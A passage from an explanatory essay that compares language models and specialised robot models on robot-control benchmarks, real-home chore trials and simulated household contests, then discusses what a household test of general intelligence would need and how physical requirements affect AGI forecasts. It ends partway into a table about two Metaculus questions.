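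The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Astra received a written description of each task and the benchmark's scoring rules, and nobody reran the robot models with that text. The text may have helped Astra, though it might not have helped the robot models much, since few of them can use long instructions. Astra also held first place only briefly, as Williams notes.

Astra's score of 22.48 per cent also depends on how the model is tested. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested an agent that put different software around the same model. The agent stacked blocks according to spoken-style instructions in every trial, compared with 40 per cent when Astra directed the hand itself, and imitated a sorting sequence in 98 per cent of trials, up from 36. Its success rate at picking an object off a moving conveyor belt was still only 34 per cent, up from 4. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied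 Intelligence?* (2026) gave the model ten demonstrations of most tasks and, in one condition, ten times the usual number of steps. Scores for "Astra on RoboDojo" can therefore come from quite different experiments.

A second simulated benchmark shows a smaller gap between companies. In *RoboARCade* (2026), which has 22 tasks, models with the virtual gripper that Hu and colleagues designed had these success rates:

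- GPT-5.6 Sol: 14.0 per cent
- Claude Opus 5: 30.3 per cent
- Claude Fable 5.1: 43.6 per cent
- GPT-6 Astra: 49.8 per cent

Each model had five attempts per task, so the six-point gap between the last two could be due to chance. Astra did almost as well with ordinary camera and depth images, at 48.3 per cent, and its average cost per attempt fell from $31.84 to $13.89. Fable 5.1 lost about seven points without the virtual gripper. If that difference is real, Astra needs less help from the interface to judge where the robot's hand is.

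### Real arms and forty moves

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, whose arms can sag and whose cameras can shift, unlike those in simulation. They stopped after the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the trials that remained, Astra seemed to understand the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

Leet and colleagues, most of whom work at Robocurve, ran a fuller comparison in October 2026. Nine models controlled the same pair of real arms in six of RoboDojo's tasks: stacking bowls, putting three objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each version of a model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Software cut off movements that were too large or beyond the arms' limits, reducing the risk of the kind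 of damage that ended the other trials.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. Models earn partial credit, with 25 points for each of the three objects placed in the safe and 100 only if they also close the lid. Leet and colleagues stress that an average near 48 reflects steady partial progress and that complete successes were fairly rare.

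Nearly all the models could identify the next step, but the weaker ones wasted actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64 per cent of its grasps, compared with 32 to 39 per cent for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The bowls were too wide to grip except by the wall, which was so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or not. The only reliable check was to lift and look. The five stronger models did this consistently and stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of attempts, while none of the other four managed more than 25 per cent. The weaker models often let go of a bowl they had already gripped so that they could grip it again.

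That check is a good example of what supporters of composite tasks have in mind, because the model had to treat the sensor as possibly faulty, devise a test and use the result.

In a total of 180 attempts at standing bottles upright, the nine models stood up one bottle 6 times and never stood up two. The arm had to stretch almost fully to reach the bottles, and the commands limited how far the hand could tilt. A person controlling the same arms might also have struggled, so these failures are weak evidence against the models.

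GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from the camera footage, including its own. It did not rank itself first, but comparing its grades with human grades on a sample of attempts would show whether it favored movements like its own. Attempts kept credit for a completed stage even if the model controlling the robot later undid it, so a robot that put three objects in the safe and then knocked one out would still have 75 points.

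Leet and colleagues calculate that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. The scale ends at 100, so a score of 48 can double only once more. The doubling time describes how quickly models caught up on six tasks, three of which may soon be too easy for the best models.

### Ten jobs for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published AA-Robotics, a first test with real robot arms, in October 2026. A month later, the company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, in which models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models work as coding agents, meaning they write and run programs and keep files as they go.

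| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows Black's mate in one, and the hand has let go |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | One dish rests in the rack |
| Laundry | Every piece from the chair is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart that the belt brings |
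| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Walking | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

A model gets five practice attempts at each task, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes, programs and skill descriptions it wrote to files. It is then scored on ten further scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as a different melody or shelf. Each scored attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files, so the model cannot keep learning during the test.

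GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 complete successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. The scores include partial credit. Astra's 61 successes account for 61 of its 71 points, so its 39 failures contributed the other 10, an average of about 26 out of 100 per failure. Fable 5.2's failures averaged about 25. The two models get about equally far when they fail, and Astra leads because it finishes more often. Its lead over Fable 5.2 is too large to plausibly be luck, but the order of Fable 5.2 and Sol is uncertain.

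Astra's successes are also concentrated in four of the ten tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. Every other model also reached the goal in every walking attempt. On the remaining six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts.

Two of those six tasks closely resemble housework, more so than the others, and all the models did badly at them. In 90 dishwasher attempts, the models got five dishes into the rack. No laundry attempt ended with any items in the machine. At least with these robot hands, the models did worse at putting a plate in a rack than at finding a checkmate and playing it, which most people would call the harder task.

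The pattern has two plausible causes. One is that the tasks differ in how hard the objects are to handle. The piano and abacus need reasoning, which general-purpose models do well, followed by a precise but simple push on something that stays where it is. Laundry changes shape in the hand and has to go through an opening, and the dish must be held at an angle and released between the prongs of a rack. The other possible cause is the equipment, because three simulated fingers may hold cloth poorly. Without a human control, the score of zero on laundry is not clear evidence that the models lack intelligence.

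In Anthropic's July tests, no model could get a simulated G1 off the floor. The perfect walking scores suggest a large advance on that result only if the models had the same help with balance in both tests.

### Learning from practice

The models had only five practice attempts, while Google's first VLA was trained on 130,000 demonstrations. The models' weights did not change, so anything they learned had to be saved in files they could reread in an unfamiliar room. By Chollet's standard, which measures skill relative to the practice needed to acquire it, this is a much better design than a test that allows unlimited practice.

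A high final score still does not prove that a model learned anything. If GPT-6.2 Astra could already use an abacus at its first attempt, the notes made no difference. Learning is the gain from practice:

gain = score with the files − score without them

Testing a model without files on the same ten scenes would provide the missing comparison. Another test would be to swap the models' files. If Sol did much better with Astra's notes than with its own, Astra's advantage would come partly from recording more useful information.

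No model learned to load the dishwasher reliably from five practice attempts. Either the models found no working method during practice, or the methods they found failed when the room changed. A model whose attempts all fail can record little except what to avoid.

Experiments with demonstrations have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on 34 RoboDojo tasks, with and without one demonstration of each task. They used the same object arrangements in both conditions, and each demonstration showed a different arrangement from the ones tested.

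| What Astra received | Successes in 340 attempts |
|---|---|
| No example | 78 (22.9%) |
| Pictures and hand positions | 61 (17.9%) |
| A description in words | 44 (12.9%) |

The drop with pictures could be chance, but the drop with words is too large for that. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new arrangement. Liu and colleagues got the opposite result when they combined demonstrations with a lasting memory of the robot's own attempts, which raised Astra's mean progress on ten RoboDojo tasks from 45.60 to 60.60. Examples may have helped there because Astra could compare them with the results of its own attempts. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the memory from that of the extra demonstrations.

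Zhang and colleagues also altered the pictures Astra received and the way its commands moved the robot, without explaining the changes. They used eight arrangements in which Astra could already pick up the right object. It succeeded in all eight with the pictures upside down, and in six with left and right mirrored. When they reversed the directions of the coordinate system, so that a command to move forward moved the hand back, it succeeded in four. In one of these attempts, it wrote in its notes that it had mixed up forward and back. Eight arrangements are too few for a precise measurement, and the new coordinate limits in the tool's description may have revealed the change. But a controller that had only memorised movements would be unlikely to pass this test at all.

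### Were the models trained for robots?

The main doubt about these results is that a company may have trained its model on large amounts of robot data, which is why adapting to a reversed arm matters. With that training, the model's skill with robots would not have emerged from text and code, and the model would be closer to a very large VLA that can also write general text.

Public statements do not settle whether these models were trained specifically for robots. Ilie and colleagues said in June 2026 that Anthropic had made no special effort to do this, but their statement does not cover Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2. Huxiu describes GPT-6 Astra as having no special robot training, but that is a journalist's description. OpenAI has a reason to train for robots. Sam Altman has said that the company will build humanoids, and Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that it leased 200,000 square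 feet for robotics in March and advertised many more robotics jobs in September.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to answer the question from test scores. Playground ranks robot-control models and sells evaluations of them, so it gains from a story in which robot skill is rising fast and companies are competing over it. Its Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks in the way that chess ratings combine results from many games. A model gains points when it outscores another on the same benchmark. For two models with ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ:

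odds that A outscores B = 10^((*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) / 400)

In November 2026, two language models held the first two places in the index, ahead of every model built for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051 points, and π0, the best robot model in the index in October 2024, has about 1,250. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so this gap of about 800 points means odds of about a hundred to one in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor.

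Playground argues that coding agents' robot ratings should follow their coding ability, because the agents control robots by writing code. Across 21 language models, they mostly do. Playground drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October and compared the newer ones with it. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the line, GPT-6.2 Sol 237 and Claude Fable 5.2 190. Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark. Under the rating formula, an extra 382 points multiplies a model's odds of beating any rival by nine. Accounting for general intelligence scores as well as coding reduces Astra's surplus only to 362. Playground infers that the companies have been fine-tuning their models for robots, but acknowledges that public results cannot establish the cause.

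It is right to be cautious. A gap above the trend shows that something other than coding ability improved, and several things would fit:

- Better vision or spatial reasoning would raise robot scores more than coding scores. Williams connects Astra's robot skill with its unusual ability to build 3D models of houses and car transmissions.
- Coding ability enters the calculation as an average percentile, which cannot go above 100, while the robot rating has no ceiling. Near the top, a large improvement in coding may move the percentile only a little and so make the robot rating look too high.
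- Thirteen models are few for a trend, and the new leaders lie at or beyond its upper end.

The second explanation does not fit Google's models well. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points, close to the trend. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating by 317 points. Something changed at OpenAI and, to a lesser degree, at Anthropic that did not change at Google, and robot training and improved vision are both natural candidates.

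Playground's method also cannot detect whether OpenAI had already trained the first Astra, GPT-6 Astra, on robot data. Playground fitted its line to models released before October, including GPT-6 Astra, so any effect of such training would be part of the baseline. The largest known jump, from 0.88 to 22.48 per cent on RoboDojo, came with that model. Playground's figures therefore apply to what changed between September and November and do not explain the earlier jump.

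Some evidence supports Playground's suspicion about the effect of robot training. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports on a small multimodal model, with nine billion parameters, that was trained on robot actions described in words. It succeeded in 17.8 per cent of attempts on a set of simulated tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of the same size, succeeded in 3.2 per cent, or 8.2 per cent when it could reason first. A company could plausibly get a similar improvement from a modest amount of robot data without changing its model's coding scores.

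A model trained on robot data could still count as generally intelligent, because the cognitive definitions of AGI in use do not depend on how a system acquired its abilities. People also need training before they can drive a crane. A model that writes software, advises on law and moves a robot has great breadth whatever its training data. But if it was trained on robot data, its success would not show that general intelligence produces physical skill as a by-product. The companies could settle this by publishing what robot data they used. If they don't, testers can use robot bodies and commands that did not exist when the model was trained, since data about ordinary two-armed robots would then be of limited help.

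### Speed, cost and touch

Roboticists agree on most of the measurements but disagree about how long they will stay true. An Nvidia project found that Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on one movement, Huxiu reports. On a BMW production line, a robot has 37 seconds to load a part, about as long as Astra takes to make two decisions. Chen Boyuan, who founded a robotics company, had the model pick up a cup and estimated that it might take 40 minutes to an hour. In another test, putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55.

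These are bad cases, and the price depends heavily on the model and the service. Among the models on Leet and colleagues' real arms, the trade-off looked like this:

| Model | Mean score | Stages completed per hour | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4 | 7.1 | $0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 42.5 | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high effort) | 38.2 | 35.5 | $1.22 |

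On OpenAI's fastest service, Astra completed 54.4 stages an hour, but each stage cost $4.51. In July the fastest model had completed 12.4 stages an hour. Argon was so slow that the robot arms sometimes overheated from holding a pose while the model computed its next move.

Playground reports that the hardest tasks on real robots take about 30 minutes and cost about $115 per completed task. The best language model succeeds in only one in ten attempts, so each attempt costs around $12 and most of the $115 is spent on failures. A more reliable model would cost much less per completed task, even at the same price per attempt.

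People who expect general models to take over robotics cite this kind of progress. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might both reason well and control movement well. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, has said that GPT-7 might completely solve robot intelligence. His company sells robot bodies and would benefit if another company supplied the AI. Companies that build specialised robot models have the opposite interest, and Chen, who leads one, argues that physical AI needs its own foundation model. He gives the example of a 100-millisecond delay, which a chatbot user wouldn't notice but which lasts about three control cycles on a robot, while the world around it keeps changing.

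Zeyu Shen of Princeton raised objections that do not depend on such interests. He told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. Faster chips address only part of this. Running the model while the arm is still moving also helps. In the nine-billion-parameter study, this cut the robot's waiting time from 35.0 to 6.9 per cent of the total with no loss of success. But a plan made during a movement is a little out of date when the movement ends, which matters more for a rolling ball than for a stationary bowl.

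Opinion is most divided on tasks that depend on touch, because the evidence is mixed. The robot maker Galbot found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when turning an object within a robot hand. Together with the puzzle piece and the insertion tasks on RoboDojo, this suggests a lasting weakness. But Huxiu describes a Tsinghua University experiment that gave Astra a few demonstrations and turned touch-sensor signals into pictures. Astra's average success rate on a set of contact tasks rose from 76.3 to 93.8 per cent, and its success rate at pulling out a stuck key rose from 30 to 90 per cent. The model could see from the pictures which side of the gripper was under pressure and changed direction accordingly.

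Some of Astra's trouble with contact came from how it was connected to the robot, since most trials gave it no information about touch. Touch information can help with a stuck key, which stays stuck while the model computes a response, but not with a cup slipping out of a wet hand, because that contact changes faster than the model can respond.

Few roboticists seem to hold either extreme view. An investor quoted by Huxiu said that someone polled more than a hundred researchers at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that autumn. About a third thought that robotics research was over. The largest group regarded models like Astra as tools, and many already use them that way. A report led by the Chinese company SenseTime compared two ways of pairing Astra with a VLA. The pair succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts when Astra only set intermediate goals, and in 25.83 per cent when Astra reviewed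 four movements proposed by the VLA before the robot made one, without new training for either model.

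## Can a specialised robot pass without being generally intelligent?

Success at a household job is strong evidence of general intelligence only if narrow systems can't do the job. After months of practice at making coffee, a robot might make it well but be able to do little else. The strength of a household test therefore depends on how well a robot can do a job after practising only that job, especially in homes it has never entered.

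### How a robot learns a chore

Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a chore by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera pictures and the operator's movements. Engineers then adjust the model until it produces similar movements when it receives similar pictures. In the simplest version, they look for the settings *θ* that make the average squared error as small as possible:

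*L*(*θ*) = (1/*M*) × Σ ‖π(*oᵢ*, *gᵢ*; *θ*) − *aᵢ*‖²

Here *M* is the number of recorded moments, *oᵢ* is the picture at moment *i*, *gᵢ* is the instruction, *aᵢ* is the operator's movement, and π(*oᵢ*, *gᵢ*; *θ*) is the movement the model would have made.

Averaging can produce a bad movement when a job has more than one good solution. If half the operators reach round the left side of a teapot and half round the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the pot. Many newer VLAs avoid this with flow matching, in which the model learns to shift random numbers step by step towards a movement like the ones the operators made, so the arm goes round one side or the other.

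In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that developers begin with a model that has already learned from text and images, so they don't have to teach it what a teapot is. They may then train it on recordings of many robots doing many jobs. Finally, they fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on demonstrations of the one job they want it to do. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs, has also used reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts, to raise success rates and speed.

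With this method, a company could rent 200 kitchens and have operators record three hours of coffee making in each. The trained robot might well make coffee in a 201st kitchen, because that kitchen would resemble some of the 200, but the 600 hours of recordings would not teach the robot to iron a shirt.

Hall expected that a robot would have to be able to learn to pass his coffee test, and so could pick up other chores too. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) do learn, but usually only when engineers collect more demonstrations and train them again. Engineers can use the same method to teach many chores, but the robot they deliver may know only one. If intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, as Chollet argues, much of it belongs to the people who choose the chore, record demonstrations and retrain the model.

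### Holson's fifteen challenges

In September 2025 Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of fifteen everyday tasks divided into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. He looked for tasks that would require more than a robot with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. He expected robots to do some of the bronze tasks within a month or two and most of the silver and gold ones in the six months after that. He thought the hardest might take a year or a year and a half.

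Physical Intelligence published its results that December. The table lists the tasks described in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

| Event | Tasks the robots did | Best medal |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out (silver), fold an inside-out T-shirt (bronze) | Silver |
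| Basic tools | Use a key (gold), make a peanut butter sandwich (silver), clean a window (bronze) | Gold |
| Fingertips | Use a dog waste bag (silver), peel an orange with a metal tool (not counted) | Silver |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan (gold), clean peanut butter off the gripper (silver), wipe a worktop (bronze) | Gold |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 challenges, which seems to include the orange task. The company does not count that task because using a tool broke the rules. The robot could not do the remaining laundry task, hanging up an inside-out dress shirt, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

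Physical Intelligence tuned its latest model, π0.6, for each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. The sock task used about eight hours of data. On average, the tuned models completed their tasks in 52 per cent of attempts and made 72 per cent progress when partial success was counted. The company says the models were often inconsistent. It doesn't report the number of attempts, so the margin of error is unknown.

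Eight hours is also much less than the total practice behind the result. An ordinary vision-language model, tuned without the company's broad robot training, completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 per cent progress. That training was evidently essential, so any comparison of the robot's learning with a person's would have to count it.

These robots are less narrow than a chess program, since a single base model could learn to use keys, wash pans and make sandwiches. An outsider chose the tasks, which makes the result more convincing than a demonstration of tasks the company had picked itself. But the company knew the tasks and could practise each one. It also made some changes, such as using stationary robots for some tasks and letting the robot pick up the key from a table instead of taking it from a person. Holson calls the results incredibly impressive but warns that the robot might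 fail with another table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards generalisation needs about ten times as much data.

Holson's mistaken forecast matters more than the medals to the argument about whether passing is enough to show general intelligence. He assumed that spreading peanut butter requires a sense of force. The robot did it with cameras on its wrists, because a knife that presses on bread visibly bends and squashes it, and a model can learn from the images how hard to push. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* also quotes his belief that keys and socks needed "dextrous many-fingered hands", but pincers were enough. A tester who picks a chore because it seems to require general intelligence could be wrong in the same way.

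### Three chores in thirty homes

In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed robots in factories, homes and navigation, assessing reliability, speed, cost and transfer for each task. It warned that a job that looks solved in a demonstration may go badly in everyday use. Transfer was the obvious gap for household VLAs. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) had called generalisation, not agility or dexterity, the biggest challenge in robotics. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure published the largest test of transfer to unfamiliar homes among the studies here.

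Figure rented thirty homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid, controlled by a new model called Helix 2.5. The company's chief executive announced that the robot was doing tasks there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). Figure had not trained the model in those homes, but it had tuned the model separately for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, using data from other places.

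| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Making beds | Pillows in place, cover flat and pulled up far enough | 94 (67%) |
| **Total** | | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

These figures come from 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report on the test and its critics. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each chore, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for that chore.

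Figure was testing its own product, chose the chores and the homes, and has committed $3.5 billion to computing power because it expects Helix to keep improving. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which would reduce bias in the marking but not in the choice of chores. The writer at 极客公园 thought the homes still looked like thirty well-lit show flats. Adcock posted four hours of video, which can't show all 420 attempts at normal speed. That would allow only 34 seconds per attempt, and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed a demonstration in which folding four towels took more than five minutes.

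#### What the human recordings added

Before tuning, Helix 2.5 learned from Index, a collection of recordings of people doing physical activities. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company gathers them through its own phone app because it found that bought data was not varied or good enough. A version of the model with the same design and chore data, but without Index, succeeded in about 9 per cent of attempts. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, gives 8 per cent, a negligible difference.

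The comparison shows that Index helped a great deal over no earlier training. It doesn't show that recordings of people are better than other preparation, because the control model started from random weights. A stronger comparison would have used a model that started from a vision-language model, as the previous Helix did, with the same chore data and in the same thirty homes.

Helix 2.5 may have been trained on many hours of the three chores, even though none of them made up more than 1.90 per cent of the Index data. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 50,400 hours a day, and 1.90 per cent of one day's recordings would be more than 950 hours. Figure may have trained Helix 2.5 on much more or less than a day's worth.

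Figure also reports a scaling law. It trained four models, each on twice as much of Index as the last, and the errors in predicting the robot's next movement shrank each time. The company used the first three models' errors to predict the fourth's almost exactly. The law covers errors in predicted movements, not how often the robot finishes a chore. Figure published success rates only for a model trained with Index and one trained without it, so they can't show whether more data would raise the success rate from 56 per cent to 90.

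#### Reliability and transfer

Tony Zhao, who co-founded the rival company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work needs both generalisation and reliability, and that this robot fails almost half the time. Sunday had reported that its own robot folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts. One attempt there meant one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them away. If its chance of success was the same for each towel, it was:

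0.62^(1/4) ≈ 0.89

The same calculation gives about 94 per cent for each of fourteen toys. These modest error rates compound over several items, which is why the scores for whole chores are much lower. Zhao's robot still looks more reliable, but the comparison is between a garment and a towel, and it doesn't show how well his robot would do in thirty unfamiliar homes.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, went further and took the 56 per cent as proof that learning by imitation cannot generalise. He holds that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time. Few people would pass that test, and the children in the Beijing standard's example earned only half the points for cleaning a room. A robot that succeeds in about 56 per cent of attempts with objects and rooms that are new to it has transferred some of what it learned.

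Helix 2.5's results are a serious problem for the claim that household tasks are sufficient evidence of general intelligence. The system did not start from a language model. Recordings of human movement and practice at three chores were enough for it to do those chores in unfamiliar homes more often than not. The published trials cover only those chores, so they are no evidence that it could plan a meal or notice a cup at the edge of a table. Folding towels in an unfamiliar home now seems to be something a narrow system can learn.

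Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University still expects laundry to reveal a lot about robot intelligence. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), he notes that no robot can reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to drying, folding and ironing them. He may be right that the whole job would reveal more than folding alone. It is harder to say whether robots can't do it because it needs general intelligence or because nobody has yet collected the demonstrations.

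### Long chores with plenty of demonstrations

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest run from Stanford, comes close to testing that. Its tasks are long household activities in a realistic simulator, and the organisers supply demonstrations. For the first round, in 2025, BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events* lists 50 tasks and 10,000 demonstrations that experts recorded by remote control, totalling more than 1,200 hours. That is 200 demonstrations and at least 24 hours per task, about three times what Physical Intelligence used for the sock.

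The four leading entries did as follows, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, which describes the results as provisional.

| Team | Full success, public tests | Full success, hidden tests | Partial credit, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2% | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| Comet (Nvidia) | 14.4% | 11.4% | 25.1% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0% | 10.8% | 15.9% |
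| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.8% | 7.6% | 12.0% |

All the full success rates are multiples of 0.2 per cent, which suggests 500 attempts per entry, ten for each task. If so, the winner completed 62 attempts on the hidden tests and Nvidia's team 57, so the order of the top two could be luck. Three of the four did worse on the hidden tests than on the public ones, most clearly Huawei's. Repeated adjustment to the public tests probably helped their scores on them.

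The winning team started from π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The team's report, *winning behavior 1k challenge*, describes a component that tracks which stage of the job the robot has reached, since the same image can require different movements at different stages. The team also added hand-written rules to compensate for gaps in the demonstrations. Even with these additions, practice on tasks known in advance was not enough for long chores in 2025.

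The contest is also the likely source of a widely quoted figure, that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) attributes it to Stanford's AI Index, and the contest winner's failure rate in the hidden tests was 87.6 per cent. If so, the figure describes one program in a simulator in November 2025 rather than robots in people's homes.

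The second round has 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) gives a deadline of mid-October 2026, with results planned for November. Teams get one attempt at each version of a task and may not assemble an entry from their best runs. The organisers also run the top few entries on hidden versions, and those scores decide the ranking. A robot may take up to ten minutes over a single action and almost eleven hours over the longest task, so even slow general-purpose models could take part. However, the tasks themselves are public, and each comes with demonstrations.

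### What a harder test would need

Supporters of household tests would try to stop specialised robots from passing by making the test hard to prepare for. Peng and colleagues would draw tasks from an unlimited supply, and Adams and colleagues would hold the test in a place the developers don't know beforehand. A company could train a robot to make beds, but not to handle every request a household might make. This approach would work only if the test met five conditions.

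Testers must use homes that the robot has never been in and that its makers did not choose. They also need many homes, because fifty attempts in one kitchen mostly measure how well the robot suits that kitchen.

The robot should learn what the job is only when it arrives, from the householder. Choosing the jobs is the hard part. If developers write the list, it will contain jobs that robots are good at, and a program that varies the positions of objects can generate endless versions of the same job. Testers could instead ask a few hundred households to write down what they want done that week, and draw the jobs from those notes.

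A specialised robot can still score well on a random draw of tasks. Suppose a company trains a robot for twenty common tasks that make up 60 per cent of what people ask for. If the robot did all twenty perfectly and nothing else, it would score 60 per cent, slightly more than Helix 2.5 did. Testers would notice if they repeated each task several times, because the robot would almost always succeed at some tasks and never at others. They should also report separately how it does on tasks it wasn't trained for.

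The makers would hand over one fixed version of the system for all tasks and not retune it. If an engineer has to load a towel version or a bed version, the engineer is doing part of the robot's job by interpreting the request. The robot itself should still be free to explore, ask questions and learn from its mistakes during a visit, since a person would do the same.

The test needs a human baseline, because some requests will be vague or nearly impossible and even a very capable robot would not score 100 per cent. Ordinary people should do the same jobs in the same unfamiliar homes. Ideally, other people would also do them by controlling the robot remotely, which would show how many failures are due to its hands and cameras. Developers who train with remote control already have the equipment and would only need to record how often the operators fail on a first attempt.

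**A stated number of trials.** If people succeed at 90 per cent of the jobs and the robot at 80 per cent, testers need about 200 jobs for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Attempts in the same home are worth less than attempts in different homes, because a dark or cluttered home makes all of them harder. Statisticians allow for this with the following formula:

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

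Here *N* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number in each home, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a home are, from 0 to 1. If Figure spread its 420 attempts evenly, it made 14 in each home. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 420 attempts would give about as much information as 183 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 56 per cent would grow from about five percentage points to about seven.

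Fung suggests also measuring how long a robot can work before somebody has to step in. This would be useful because remote help can make a robot look more capable than it is. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's models in its robots for customers reports that better models have reduced fatigue in its "remote intervention team". A test should therefore count every intervention, including remote ones.

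The studies meet these conditions as follows.

| | Physical Intelligence (December 2025) | Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen homes | None reported | Yes, 30, chosen by Figure | Simulated homes, hidden test versions |
| Unannounced tasks | No, public for three months | No, three chosen by Figure | No, all 50 public |
| No retuning | No, tuned for each task | None in the homes, but tuned for each chore beforehand | Demonstrations of every task beforehand |
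| Human baseline | None through the robot, though Holson did the tasks himself | None reported | None, though people recorded the demonstrations through the robot |
| Stated number of trials | No | Yes, 420 | Not on the leaderboard, apparently 500 |

The supporters' answer depends most on keeping the tasks secret, and no study did this. The results show that specialised robots can learn particular chores, and in Figure's case do them in new homes, but not that they could cope with whatever a householder asks. How well they would do in a test with secret tasks is unknown. A very low score would support the claim that open-ended requests separate general systems from narrow ones. If tuning for a few hundred chores were enough to handle most requests, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

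Even a robot that passed might not be an AGI. A robot that can do whatever people ask in 200 unfamiliar homes must understand language, plan, find things and recover from mistakes, so it would be odd to dismiss it as a collection of narrow skills. But households rarely ask for a geometry proof or a legal contract. Chollet would credit such a robot with broad generalisation within one area of life, and Morris and colleagues would want to know how it handles the cognitive tasks that never come up at home. Supporters could add those tasks to the draw, much as Nilsson's employment test includes desk jobs. Passing would then be much better evidence of general intelligence, but housework would be only one part of the test.

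## How a physical requirement changes forecasts of AGI

People who give a date for AGI are often forecasting different events. Some mean a machine that can do desk work, while others mean one that can also do physical work. The choice of definition hardly affects the date if physical ability arrives soon after cognitive ability. But if physical ability lags by decades, the same person could forecast AGI in two years under the first definition and in thirty under the second.

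### Two questions and a model car

The public forecasting website Metaculus has had two questions about AGI open since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets a test that needs no robot, while *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires one. In both, a single system must meet every criterion.

| | Question without a robot | Question with a robot |
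|---|---|---|
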